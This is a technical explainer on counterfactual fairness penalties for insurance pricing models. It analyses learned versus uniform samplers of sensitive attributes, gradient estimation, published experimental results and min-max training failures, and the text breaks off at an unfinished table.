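Under this objective, keeping the €70 surcharge is better than removing it if removal would increase the average squared prediction error by more than 4.9λ. Even a million draws per driver wouldn't change the best predictor, because a uniform draw already gives an unbiased estimate of the mean gap (one that is right on average).

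The insurer could raise λ, but this would also increase the penalty on every small difference elsewhere. Making λ a thousand times larger would give the rare region as much weight as the whole space had before, and would probably push the predictor close to charging everyone the same price. A learned sampler moves probability towards the largest gaps. Taking the worst of several uniform draws also gives large gaps more weight.

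The estimated mean gap is also noisy. In a batch of 100 drivers with one draw each, there is a 90% chance that no draw lands in the region, and then the gradient contains no information about the surcharge. If exactly one draw lands there, the batch's average gap is 49, ten times the true mean. Even over an epoch of 5,000 draws, the standard error of the estimate is about 45% of the true mean.

More draws per driver, larger batches and smaller training steps all reduce this noise. *Importance sampling* also reduces it, by drawing more often from the region and giving those draws less weight to compensate. None of these changes the 4.9. An insurer whose only problem is noisy training can therefore keep the uniform objective and use more computation, but an insurer who cares about the €70 surcharge for its own sake needs a different objective.

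### When a fixed sampler is enough

If the attribute has only a few values, the insurer can list them all and check each gap, which leaves little for a learned sampler to find.

A uniform sampler should also work well for one continuous attribute if predictions change smoothly with it. Suppose a driver's price can change by at most €10 for each year of age. A €70 surcharge at 20 must then be at least €60 at 21, €50 at 22, and so on. It affects at least seven of the 50 ages, so each draw has at least a 14% chance of landing on one of them. The mean squared difference in price is at least 280, compared with 98 for model Q, whose surcharge disappears after a single year. Smoothness helps much less with several attributes. If the same limit of €10 per step applies to three attributes with 50 values each, the surcharge could be confined to less than 0.3% of the combinations.

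Finally, the insurer may want to reduce the mean gap itself, for example because a regulator assesses the average influence of age on prices. A uniform sampler is then the natural choice, provided the regulator's average also gives every age equal weight. Since the uniform objective already targets this average, another sampler could achieve a lower mean gap at the same accuracy only if it made optimisation easier or helped the predictor generalise better to new drivers.

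## Training a distribution to seek the largest gap

A uniform sampler gives very little weight to a surcharge that affects 0.1% of the sensitive space. Grari and colleagues therefore propose a sampler that learns where to draw. A neural network outputs the distribution of comparison ages, and training adjusts this network to raise the expected gap while it adjusts the predictor to lower it:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim P_\phi(a'\mid u_i)}\big[\big(h_\theta(\tilde{x}_i,a_i)-h_\theta(x'_i,a')\big)^2\big]\Big].$$

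Here x̃ is the generator's reconstruction of the driver at their real age, and x′ is the same driver at the comparison age a′. The expectation is also over the driver's possible codes and the generator's noise. This objective differs from the uniform one only in the distribution of a′, which now depends on the sampler's parameters φ and the driver's code u. Since φ doesn't appear in the prediction loss, changing φ can raise the objective only by raising the expected gap.

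### The algorithm

Each training step takes a batch of drivers and repeats steps 1 to 5 for each of them:

1. Infer a code u from the driver's features, age and claims cost.
2. Feed u to the sampler network, which outputs a mean μ and a variance σ².
3. Draw a number z from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
4. Squash z into the interval from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and stretch the result to the attribute's range: a′ = a_min + (a_max − a_min) × s.
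5. Generate the driver from u at the real age and at a′, and square the difference between the two predictions.
6. Change φ to raise the batch's average gap, keeping the predictor fixed.
7. Change θ to lower the prediction loss plus λ times the average gap, keeping the sampler fixed.

The encoder and decoder stay fixed after the generator's earlier training. In their experiments, Grari and colleagues use a sampler network with two hidden layers and a predictor with three. They draw one counterfactual per person at each step and alternate between updating φ and θ with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. If the attribute has only a few values, they list them all instead of training a sampler.

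### The squashed normal distribution

The sigmoid keeps every draw in range, whereas a plain normal distribution would sometimes produce an age of 5 or 130, for which the generator has no data. Clipping draws to the nearest limit would also keep them in range, but a small change in μ would not move a clipped draw, so that draw would contribute nothing to the sampler's training. The sigmoid avoids this problem because its slope is never exactly zero.

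Reinforcement learning researchers use nearly the same construction for actions with a limited range, such as the force of a motor. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) describes a normal distribution squashed by tanh as the most common choice for continuous control. Since tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1, the tanh and sigmoid versions differ only in scale.

The density of the comparison age is

$$p(a'\mid u)=\frac{\mathcal{N}(z;\mu,\sigma^2)}{(a_{\max}-a_{\min})\,s(1-s)},$$

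where the denominator accounts for the squashing and stretching. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) gives the corresponding formula for tanh. The seven steps above need only draws, not the density, but the formula shows what shapes the sampler can take. With μ = 0 and σ = 1.7, the density stays within about 14% of the uniform one over the middle 90% of the range, so a learned sampler can start out almost uniform. A small σ gives a single narrow peak. With μ = 0 and a variance above 2, there are two peaks, which move towards the ends of the range as the variance grows. The sampler therefore cannot put sharp peaks at both 35 and 60 for the same driver.

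With several attributes, the network outputs a separate mean and variance for each, and the attributes are drawn independently given u, which can waste draws. Suppose the largest gaps for a driver are at "young and rich" and "old and poor". If the sampler covers both by drawing each age group and each income group half the time, half its draws will be "young and poor" or "old and rich".

More flexible distributions may not help much. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) train image classifiers to withstand small malicious pixel changes drawn from a learned, tanh-squashed normal distribution. They also tried a network that turns random noise directly into pixel changes, without assuming a shape for the distribution. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the classifier trained this way was right on 49.8% of images under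 all the attacks they used, compared with 50.0% for one trained with a similar network that outputs a mean and variance.

### How a gradient passes through a random draw

Updating the sampler requires knowing how the gap would change if μ or σ changed slightly. The random draw makes this harder to calculate, because if the draw is 52 years, the gap is evaluated at 52 and μ no longer appears in the expression.

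The solution, which Grari and colleagues take from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, is to rewrite the draw as

$$z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

This is the *reparameterisation trick*. It gives z the same distribution as before, but all the randomness is now in ε, which doesn't depend on the sampler. Once ε has a value, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivatives 1 and ε. The chain rule does the rest. Writing h(a′) for the prediction when the generator gives the driver age a′, and h(a) for the prediction at the real age,

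$$\frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial\mu}=2\big(h(a')-h(a)\big)\times h'(a')\times(a_{\max}-a_{\min})\times s(1-s),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial\sigma}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial\,\text{gap}}{\partial\mu}.$$

The slope h′(a′) includes the direct effect of age on the prediction and its effect through the car, the mileage and the other generated features. The gradient therefore passes back through the predictor and the generator before it reaches the sampler, so both must be differentiable. Grari and colleagues test decision trees with several rival methods but not with their own, which needs gradients. A categorical generated feature, such as the make of a car, would cause a similar problem unless the modeller replaces it with something smooth, such as the probability of each make.

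Another method, the score-function estimator, needs only the value of the gap, not its derivative, so it works with trees and categories. It multiplies the gap by the derivative of the log-density of z, which is ε/σ with respect to μ. Kingma and Welling rejected it for their own purposes because its variance is very high.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of these methods, points out that the ranking can reverse when the function changes very sharply. Model Q, which adds €70 at age 20 and nothing at other ages, is an extreme case. A draw at 40 gives a slope of zero, so the reparameterised gradient contains no information about the surcharge. The score-function estimator also gets no information from a draw at 40, but a draw at exactly 20 would raise the probability of drawing 20 again. A neural network's predictions are usually smoother, so the price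 would rise gradually on either side of 20. Even then, some draws have to land where the price is rising before the sampler can move towards the peak.

### One step by hand

Suppose a predictor's score rises by 0.02 per year of age, counting both direct and indirect effects. The driver is 75, and the age range is 18 to 98. Suppose also that the noise ε is zero, so z equals μ, and that μ starts at 0.

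- The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the comparison age is 18 + 80 × 0.5 = 58.
- The score at 58 is 17 × 0.02 = 0.34 lower than at 75, so the gap is 0.34² = 0.116.
- The gradient is 2 × (−0.34) × 0.02 × 80 × 0.25 = −0.272.

The gradient is negative because a lower μ gives a younger driver and a larger gap. A gradient ascent step of size 1 adds the gradient to μ, lowering it to −0.272. The sigmoid is now 0.432, the comparison age is about 52.6, and the gap is 0.201.

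The table continues the calculation with the same predictor and no noise.

| Sampler steps | μ | Comparison age | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 58.0 | 0.116 |
| 1 | −0.27 | 52.6 | 0.201 |
| 2 | −0.62 | 45.9 | 0.338 |
| 3 | −1.05 | 38.8 | 0.525 |
| 5 | −1.90 | 28.4 | 0.868 |
| 10 | −3.09 | 21.5 | 1.146 |

The largest gap is 1.30, at age 18. The comparison age approaches 18 ever more slowly, because the factor s(1 − s), which comes from the squashing, shrinks near the end of the range. It reaches 19 after about 26 steps. The slowdown matters little here, since the gap at 19 is already 1.25, but it would matter more if the predictions for 18-year-olds and 19-year-olds were very different.

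With noise, individual steps can go in the wrong direction. If σ = 1 and μ = 0, about 18% of draws are above 75, and these push μ up, towards 98. The average gradient is still −0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between single draws. The score-function estimator has the same average but a standard deviation of 0.49, so it would need about seven times as many draws for the same precision. The difference is much larger with a narrower sampler. At σ = 0.1, the standard deviations are about 0.03 and 1.3. Subtracting a constant from the gap, a standard correction that the survey recommends, would reduce the 1.3 to about 0.4.

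The noise also gives a gradient for the spread, σ, which averages about +0.16 at μ = 0 and σ = 1. The sampler therefore widens at first as it moves towards younger ages. The gradient is positive because the gap curves upwards, so a draw on the younger side of the mean increases the gap more than an equally distant draw on the older side reduces it.

One draw per person is therefore a reasonable choice, although it leaves each person's gradient noisy. Everyone shares one sampler network, so much of the noise averages out over a batch. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per record was enough for their autoencoder with batches of about 100. According to the survey, steeper functions may need more draws.

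### Why the sampler receives the code

The age with the largest gap varies from person to person. Suppose there are two 45-year-old drivers, one reckless and one cautious, and the predictor gives the reckless driver a gap of 4,900 at age 20 and 100 at age 90, and the reverse for the cautious driver. Without the code, a sampler has to use the same distribution for both. If it always draws age 20, the gap is 4,900 for the reckless driver and 100 for the cautious one, an average of 2,500. A sampler that receives the code can draw 20 for the reckless driver and 90 for the cautious one, which raises the average to 4,900.

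Grari and colleagues give this as their main reason for using u as an input. They add that it reduces the risk of getting stuck at a suboptimal solution, although a code that is independent of age contains no information about the driver's actual age.

Sharing one network across all drivers also takes less computation than fitting a separate mean and variance for each driver at each training step. Dong and colleagues tried both approaches on images. Their separate version takes seven gradient steps per image before each update of the classifier and averages five draws at each step. The shared version uses one draw and trains faster, because what it learns from one image can carry over to others.

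Classifiers trained with the shared network were only slightly less robust, getting 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images right under all attacks, compared with 50.6% for those trained with separate distributions. The shared network was noticeably worse at finding failures in an ordinary classifier with no protection. Separate distributions found a damaging change for every test image, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 0%. The shared network reduced it only to 9.2%, missing the failure on about one image in eleven. Dong and colleagues suspect that the network is too limited to learn the right region for every input. An insurer's network may well miss less, because a driver has one age to change while an image has thousands of pixel values. Even so, the result shows that a shared network can miss gaps that a separate search for each person would find.

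### Does attention to the hardest areas give fairness everywhere?

Grari and colleagues justify the method with the proverb "Who can do more can do less". They argue that if training concentrates on the hardest areas of the sensitive space, we can expect fairness everywhere.

For a single driver, this is correct if the sampler finds the true maximum and the predictor reduces it to zero, because all the other gaps must then be zero too. The same reasoning works for approximate fairness, because if the largest gap is below some limit, every other gap and the mean gap are too.

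Sampling from a distribution instead of choosing a single age also makes no difference in principle. The average gap cannot exceed the largest gap, and it comes arbitrarily close when the distribution is narrow enough around the worst age. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, prove a similar equivalence for classifiers under attack, even though their distributions cannot put all their probability on a single point. They conclude that training doesn't have to find the exact worst case.

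They also show that the best distribution, for a given limit on how concentrated it may be, draws each input with a probability proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the method would draw comparison ages in proportion to their gaps. For the 75-year-old, 72% of draws would then be below age 40, compared with 28% for a uniform sampler. The expected gap would be 0.74, more than double the uniform sampler's 0.33 but little more than half the true maximum of 1.30.

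In practice, the search is often incomplete. The expected gap under the sampler cannot exceed the worst gap, so a low value during training may mean that the predictor is fair or that the sampler is concentrated in the wrong place. After one step in the worked example, the expected gap is 0.201, while the worst gap is 1.30. If the sampler starts above 75, it moves towards 98, where the gap is only 0.21. Robey and colleagues stress that gradient methods are not guaranteed to find even a nearly worst case. They add that the search has few adjustable quantities, so it lacks the many alternative routes that seem to help large networks train well.

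The proverb also doesn't extend from one driver to all drivers, because the objective takes something close to each person's worst gap and then averages over people. If one driver in a thousand has a gap of 4,900 and everyone else has none, the average is 4.9, the same small number that a uniform sampler produced for a surcharge in 0.1% of the sensitive space. The learned sampler removes only the averaging over ages. To protect the worst-treated driver, an insurer would also need to give more weight to the people with the largest gaps.

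### What a finite fairness weight leaves behind

If age helps to predict claims, the largest gap stays above zero even with a perfect search. Training stops reducing the gap once a further reduction would increase the prediction error by more than it lowers the penalty.

A simple case shows how much can remain. Suppose training can change only the score's slope b, the increase per year of age. Accuracy alone would set it at 0.02, and any other slope adds 225 × (0.02 − b)² to the prediction error, where 225 is the variance of the drivers' ages. To keep the arithmetic short, use the 75-year-old's gap as the penalty for everyone. A sampler that has found age 18 gives a penalty of λ × (57b)² = 3,249λb². For a uniform sampler, the average squared distance from 75 is about 822, so the penalty is 822λb². The best slope is

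$$b=0.02\times\frac{225}{225+\lambda D},$$

where D is 3,249 for the learned sampler and 822 for the uniform one.

| λ | Worst gap left, learned | Added prediction error, learned | Worst gap left, uniform | Added prediction error, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.218 | 0.031 | 0.697 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.0055 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.089 | 0.0009 | 0.085 |

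The learned sampler always leaves a smaller worst gap than the uniform sampler at the same λ, but it also reduces accuracy more. The uniform sampler with λ = 3.95 gives exactly the same predictor as the learned sampler with λ = 1. When the predictor can only change one slope, learning where to sample has the same effect as raising the fairness weight.

Comparing two samplers at the same λ can therefore be misleading. It is better to compare them at the same accuracy, or to plot accuracy against fairness over a range of values of λ. When the predictor can correct one area separately from the others, the learned sampler can raise the penalty in that area without penalising small differences elsewhere more heavily, which a larger λ cannot do. For example, once the sampler has found the €70 surcharge in 0.1% of the space, it raises the penalty there from 4.9λ to as much as 4,900λ.

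### Setting the fairness weight

The usual way to choose λ is to train the predictor at several values and compare the results. Grari and colleagues did this with ten values on the Crime data, training five times at each. Kher and colleagues repeated training and testing three to five times at each value, because the random draws and starting weights also affect the result. A value that works for one dataset may not work for another, because the gap and the prediction loss can be in different units. For a yes-or-no outcome, for example, the gap is a squared difference in log-odds, while the loss is usually a cross-entropy.

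Robey and colleagues criticise fixed weights for this reason and propose learning the weight during training. The user sets a limit on one of the two quantities, and the weight rises whenever that quantity is over the limit. They limited the error on ordinary images and minimised the error under attack. An insurer could instead minimise the prediction error and set a limit δ on the expected gap, updating the weight after each step by

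$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{expected gap}-\delta)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. The limit is easier to discuss with a regulator than λ, since a δ of 100 squared euros corresponds to a typical difference of €10. It applies only to the gap that the sampler finds, however, so a poor sampler would make λ too small.

The experimental case for learning the weight is weaker than Robey and colleagues suggest. On CIFAR-10, they tested ten fixed weights from 0.1 to 1.0, and none gave more than 49.5% accuracy under a strong attack. With a learned weight they reached 50.1% and 51.7% at two settings of the limit, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 85.0% and 82.1%, compared with 86.4% for the best fixed weight. At a third setting, the learned weight did worse than that fixed weight on both measures, with 86.0% on ordinary images and 48.4% under attack. They didn't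 test fixed weights below 0.1, which would have put more emphasis on robustness. The two approaches may offer much the same trade-off, in which case the main benefit of a learned weight is that the user can choose a limit directly.

### Balancing the two updates

The predictor's update treats the sampler as fixed, although the sampler will respond to any change in the predictor. Dong and colleagues prove that if the inner problem has a single best distribution and the sampler has reached it, the gradient with the sampler fixed equals the gradient of the worst-case objective. The sampler's response can be ignored because, at a maximum, a small shift in the distribution doesn't change the objective to first order.

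A sampler that is still moving toward the largest gap doesn't meet this condition. In the worked example, updating the predictor after one sampler step would respond to the gap at age 52.6, not the one at 18. If the score is linear in age, this update still moves the slope in the right direction. With a more flexible predictor, the update may correct the score around 52 and leave the score at 18 almost unchanged.

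Taking several sampler steps for each predictor step brings the sampler closer to its maximum. Dong and colleagues' seven steps with five draws each require 35 evaluations of the classifier per image, which is why they also developed the shared network. An insurer who keeps one sampler network throughout training can build on earlier batches instead of starting again for each one. Alternating single steps can then be enough if the predictor changes slowly compared with the sampler. A smaller learning rate for the predictor has a similar effect to extra sampler steps and needs less computation per step, but training takes longer.

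The right balance also changes as training succeeds. In the worked example, the sampler's gradient is proportional to the square of the score's slope. If the predictor reduces the slope from 0.02 to 0.002, the first gradient shrinks from −0.272 to −0.0027, and a plain step of size 1 moves the comparison age by about 0.05 years instead of 5.4. The sampler would therefore almost stop moving when the remaining gaps are small and hard to find.

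Adam largely prevents this because it divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. For the same reason, changing λ has little effect on how fast the sampler moves, even though λ multiplies its gradient. The disadvantage is that the sampler still takes normal-sized steps when the predictor is almost fair and the gradient may be mostly noise from the generator. The sampler needs some freedom to move at that stage, but too much makes it wander. Limiting the spread can help control this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that programs with squashed normal distributions commonly restrict log σ to a range such as −20 to 2, partly to stop the distribution from collapsing to a single choice. At the lower limit, however, σ is about two billionths, so for a sampler of ages this range would prevent numerical errors but would not prevent collapse in practice.

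## What the experiments measured and found

Grari and colleagues compared the uniform and learned samplers on the four datasets with continuous attributes that they had used to test the generator. The Motor data come from a 2015 pricing competition run by the French Institute of Actuaries. The synthetic insurance data describe 5,000 invented customers whose ages, hidden traits, cars and claims costs come from known equations.

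Of the three real datasets, only Motor has counterfactual individuals who are people. In the US Census and Crime data, each one is a place, such as a census tract with a different percentage of women. A small gap in those two datasets means that the prediction for a place hardly depends on who lives there, but it does not show that the predictor is fair to any one resident.

The score is the gap averaged over 1,000 counterfactual versions of each person, then over everyone in the test set. Training compares two generated versions of a person, but the score compares a generated version with the real record, so errors in regenerating a person's features can raise the score. The figures seem to be in normalised units, with an outcome variance of 1. Predicting the average for everyone would then give an error of about 1, and a gap of 0.01 would correspond to a typical difference of 0.1 standard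 deviations.

### Mean gaps under the two samplers

The table shows the results when the generator had an opponent to remove age from the codes. "Error" is the mean squared prediction error.

| Data | Error, no penalty | Gap, no penalty | Error, uniform | Gap, uniform | Error, learned | Gap, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census | 0.274 | 0.0615 | 0.289 | 0.0009 | 0.290 | 0.0008 |
| Motor | 0.938 | 0.0285 | 0.941 | 0.0009 | 0.940 | 0.0005 |
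| Crime | 0.412 | 0.7412 | 0.452 | 0.0154 | 0.445 | 0.0076 |
| Synthetic insurance | 0.454 | 0.2490 | 0.572 | 0.0014 | 0.568 | 0.0013 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having a penalty at all. On every dataset, the uniform sampler achieves at least 98% of the learned sampler's reduction.

The learned sampler makes the most difference on Crime, where it halves the remaining gap. The typical difference between two versions of the same place falls from 0.86 standard deviations with no penalty to 0.12 with the uniform sampler and 0.09 with the learned one. On Motor the remaining gap also falls by almost half, but both values are so small that rounding affects the comparison. On US Census and the synthetic data, the two samplers' results differ by one unit in the last printed digit.

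The penalty reduces accuracy very little on Motor, but the predictor had little accuracy to lose, since even without the penalty it explains only about 6% of the variation in the outcome. On the synthetic data, where age has a strong effect on claims, the penalty raises the error by about a quarter.

On Crime, the learned sampler also has a slightly lower prediction error than the uniform one. This is evidence that it does more than strengthen the penalty, since a larger λ would normally reduce the gap but increase the error. However, when the training counterfactuals come from a generator without an opponent, the learned sampler has a smaller gap and a larger error on all four datasets, as one would expect from a larger λ. On Crime, the gap falls only from 0.2938 to 0.2881, while the error rises from 0.407 to 0.418.

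### Could the differences be due to chance?

Grari and colleagues report no standard deviations for these results, but their table gives two sets of results for predictors trained without a penalty, one for each generator. These predictors never use counterfactual individuals, so the choice of generator cannot affect their training. Their prediction errors agree on three datasets, but on Crime they are 0.412 and 0.381. That difference of 0.031 is over four times the difference between the two samplers' errors on Crime, so the learned sampler's small advantage in accuracy there may well be noise.

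The gaps of the unpenalised predictors also differ (0.0615 and 0.0433 on US Census), although Grari and colleagues say they measured all of them with the same kind of generator. If these are repeated runs of one procedure, a difference of 0.0001 between samplers is not meaningful. The halving on Crime is harder to dismiss because the two unpenalised gaps there differ by only 3%, but small gaps left after training may vary more than large ones.

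The direction of the differences is more consistent than their size. The learned sampler has the smaller gap in all eight comparisons (four datasets, each with two generators). If the samplers were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen about 0.4% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both generators use the same four datasets. The learned sampler probably lowers the mean gap a little, but these results don't establish how reliably.

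### Results on the true counterfactuals

The equations give the correct 20-year-old version of a 45-year-old synthetic customer, so Grari and colleagues could also measure the gap without a trained generator.

| Generator used in training | Sampler | Prediction error | Gap on generated versions | Gap on true versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With opponent | No penalty | 0.454 | 0.2490 | 1.1248 |
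| With opponent | Uniform | 0.572 | 0.0014 | 0.2013 |
| With opponent | Learned | 0.568 | 0.0013 | 0.2000 |
| Without opponent | No penalty | 0.454 | 0.2919 | 1.1338 |
| Without opponent | Uniform | 0.531 | 0.1968 | 0.3303 |
| Without opponent | Learned | 0.546 | 0.1743 | 0.3188 |

With the better generator, the penalty removes over 99% of the gap on generated versions but only 82% of the gap on true ones. The remaining true gap is about 150 times the remaining generated gap and corresponds to a typical difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The choice of sampler hardly changes the remaining true gap (0.2013 versus 0.2000), and this difference is smaller than the one between the two unpenalised predictors.

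One reason for the discrepancy is that the same kind of generator supplies both the training examples and the test. A predictor can learn to treat that generator's versions of a driver alike without treating the true versions alike. The last two rows support this explanation. Those predictors were trained on one generator's drivers and tested on another's, and their true gaps are less than twice their generated gaps. Adding the opponent makes the final predictor over 130 times fairer on generated versions but only about 1.6 times fairer on true versions, so the generated scores alone greatly overstate the improvement.

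Random noise may explain another part. The equations add noise to each customer's features. Grari and colleagues describe sampling the true counterfactuals from the true codes, which suggests they draw new noise for each version. If so, even a predictor with no age effect would have a positive gap.

The published equations allow a rough estimate of the gap. A customer's claims cost is almost exactly 14 × age + 40 × the sum of five hidden traits. Vehicle age is the most informative feature about these traits. It equals 7 + 0.1 × the customer's age + the first three traits + noise with a variance of 1. A predictor can subtract the part due to the customer's age and use the rest. The three traits have a total variance of 7, so the most accurate weight on this corrected vehicle age is 40 × 7/8 = 35. Predictions for two versions of the same customer with separate noise then differ by a mean square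 of 2 × 35² = 2,450. If the stated spread of 5 in customers' ages is a standard deviation, costs have a variance of 24,100, so the gap in normalised units is about 0.10.

That is half of the 0.2000. The other half is still over 70 times the gap on generated versions, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

The equations also help explain why the samplers perform so similarly here. Each extra year of age adds the same amount to everyone's claims cost, and its effect on each feature is the same for everyone. A predictor that has learned these relationships has its largest gap at whichever end of the age range is farther from the customer's real age. There is no narrow surcharge for the samplers to find, and a uniform draw almost anywhere reveals the same slope. A synthetic dataset with a surcharge like model Q's would have been a much better test of the learned sampler.

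### Results with binary attributes

Grari and colleagues' binary experiments test only the generator and the penalty, because a binary attribute leaves no sampler to train. In a binary version of the insurance scenario, the penalty cut the true gap from 0.1838 to 0.0014, while accuracy fell from 99.5% to 93.2%. When group matching replaced the opponent, the true gap was still 0.1557. Training therefore does not always leave a large true gap, although the binary version may contain less noise.

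On three real datasets with binary attributes, the penalty reduced the generated gap by at least 98% and lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On the Adult census records, for example, the gap fell from 0.0114 to 0.0002 and accuracy from 84.2% to 83.7%. These gaps again come from the researchers' own generator.

A further experiment on Adult supports Grari and colleagues' argument for correcting the predictor instead of the data. Changing everyone's sex in data from CFGAN, a generator that removes unfairness, shifted the share of high incomes by only 0.017. But the same change shifted the share of high-income predictions by 0.142 for a neural network trained on those data. Their own network's share shifted by 0.0007, and the network was more accurate, at 84.4% compared with 81.3%.

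### The missing worst gaps

Grari and colleagues do not report the worst gaps, although a learned sampler is meant to find them. On Crime, a mean gap of 0.0076 could mean that almost every comparison differs by about 0.09 standard deviations, or that 0.76% of comparisons differ by one full standard deviation and the rest do not differ at all. An insurer would want to know which, and the 1,000 predictions per person that went into the average could have been used to at least estimate each person's largest gap.

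The choice of score may also have put the learned sampler at a disadvantage. For the true counterfactuals, the 1,000 comparison values are uniform over the range, so the score is the same average that the uniform sampler is designed to reduce. The learned sampler has a different objective and still does slightly better. Its advantage on worst gaps could be larger than the table suggests, or zero if the sampler settles in the wrong part of the range.

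An equally serious limitation is that they tested only one sensitive attribute at a time, although they designed the learned sampler for several. They write that one can "reasonably expect even better results" with more, which is plausible because a small region's share of the space shrinks quickly as attributes are added. But more attributes also make the sampler's own search harder, and they did not test which effect is larger.

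### One 75-year-old driver

The only direct evidence of where the learned sampler draws is a plot for one person in the Motor data, a 75-year-old whom Grari and colleagues picked at random. They stopped training long before convergence, while the predictor was still clearly unfair, and plotted the difference in prediction for 1,000 ages from the uniform sampler and 30 from the learned one. The learned sampler drew mostly younger ages, where the differences were largest, and very few ages near 75.

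This confirms that the gradient reaches the sampler and moves it in the right direction. The case was easy, though, because the largest differences were at ages far below the driver's real age. The sampler only had to move towards younger ages, much as in the worked example with ages 18 to 98. The plot does not show what happens when the differences for a driver have two separate peaks, or when the predictor has removed the large difference and only small ones remain.

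A single success is also very weak evidence of how often the sampler succeeds. Even if it found the right region for only one driver in 20, a randomly chosen driver would produce a plot like this 5% of the time. Repeating the comparison for every driver in the test set would have shown how often the sampler misses.

### A different penalty with random sampling

Kher and colleagues object to the squared difference itself, because comparing the means of two samples can give zero even when the distributions differ. Their example is two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 2.

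The objection is correct for a difference between averages, but Grari and colleagues' training penalty takes the squared difference between two single draws and averages afterwards. If P and Q are independent draws from the two distributions, with means μ and variances σ²,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P-Q)^2\big]=(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2+\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2.$$

For Kher and colleagues' example, this gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so the penalty captures the difference. In practice, the two draws share a latent code, which can make them more alike. Even so, the penalty is zero only if the two predictions always agree, in which case their distributions are equal.

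The actual weakness is that, by the same formula, fresh noise makes the penalty positive even when the two distributions are equal. The penalty therefore lowers the weight the predictor puts on noisy features, even harmless ones. In the insurance example, the corrected vehicle age contains no information about the customer's age, but if the generator draws new noise for each version, a λ of 1 lowers the best weight on it from 35 to 28.

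Kher and colleagues' own penalty avoids this problem, at least with enough draws. They draw several codes for each person, compute the predictions at the real age and at a comparison age, and measure the squared MMD between the two sets of predictions. The squared MMD should be close to zero if the distributions are equal.

It has a drawback for anyone interested in the worst gap. If a person's prediction at each age is nearly certain and the two predictions differ by d, the penalty is

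$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{\varrho}}-\frac{2}{\sqrt{\varrho+d^2}},$$

where ϱ is a positive constant that the user chooses. However large d becomes, the penalty stays below 2/√ϱ. With ϱ = 100 squared euros, a €10 difference costs 0.059 and a €70 difference costs 0.172. The larger difference therefore counts about three times as much as the smaller one, compared with 49 times under the squared penalty. A much larger ϱ makes the two penalties nearly proportional, so the user has to choose it with the size of the possible surcharges in mind.

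Kher and colleagues trained predictors on the synthetic insurance and Crime data with both penalties at several values of λ. They plotted accuracy against fairness, fitted a straight line to the results for each penalty, and compared the areas under the lines. Their penalty did better on this comparison. However, their proposed measure of fairness is the same distance that their penalty trains a predictor to reduce, which favours their penalty. The area under a straight line can also hide a range of λ where the other penalty does better.

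They drew all comparison values from a standard normal distribution, so their experiments did not test the learned sampler. One could combine the two ideas by using a learned sampler to choose the ages and MMD to compare the predictions.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have used Grari and colleagues' method as a baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between its two samplers. Ma and colleagues wrote their own implementation of it for the law-school simulations in which their method did better. The sensitive attribute in those simulations was sex, with two values, so the results concern the generator and the penalty.

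Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, address several continuous sensitive attributes at once, the setting that motivated the learned sampler. They know of only one earlier method for continuous attributes, evidently that of Grari and colleagues, and include it among their baselines. They criticise it for using a generic loss that does not explicitly guarantee counterfactual fairness.

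Their alternative needs neither a generator nor a sampler. Before training, they change the features as little as possible, measured by total squared change, so that none correlates with any sensitive attribute. They prove that a predictor using these features is counterfactually fair if the features and sensitive attributes are jointly normal, because uncorrelated variables are then independent. On two simulated and three real datasets, they report fairer outcomes than existing methods at comparable accuracy.

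Comparing this method with Grari and colleagues' cannot isolate the effect of the sampler, because everything else differs too. Whether a sampler is worth using may depend on how age affects the features. In the synthetic insurance data, age shifts every feature along a straight line, so removing the features' correlation with age would remove almost all of age's influence on them. But if a feature jumped only at age 20, removing its correlation with age would leave nearly all of the jump, and a predictor could still use it to add a surcharge at that age.

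## How the min-max training gets stuck, collapses or cycles

A learned sampler can settle on an age where the gap is only a local maximum. It can also collapse to drawing a single age, or alternate between ages as the predictor corrects the gap at one and then the other. The training curves can look normal in all three cases because they show only the gaps at the ages the sampler draws.

### The wrong side of the real age

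For the 75-year-old driver in the worked example, the gap is zero at age 75 and rises on both sides, to 1.30 at age 18 and 0.21 at age 98. The sampler follows the slope upward, so a narrow sampler that starts at 88 moves to 98 and stays there. Age 98 is a *sub-optimum*, meaning that no small change raises the gap, though a much larger gap exists elsewhere.

For this driver, a stuck sampler is worse than drawing ages uniformly with no learning, which would give an average gap of 0.33. If training can change only the score's slope, a sampler stuck at age 98 with λ = 1 leaves a worst gap of 0.116. A uniform sampler leaves 0.060, and a sampler that has found age 18 leaves 0.0055. A more flexible predictor could do worse still by removing the differences above age 75 and leaving those below it unchanged.

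Whether the sampler gets stuck depends on its spread as well as its starting point. The table shows the average gradient on μ when the sampler is centred on age 88 (μ = 1.95). A positive gradient moves the sampler towards age 98.

| Spread σ | Share of draws below 75 | Average gradient on μ |
|---|---|---|
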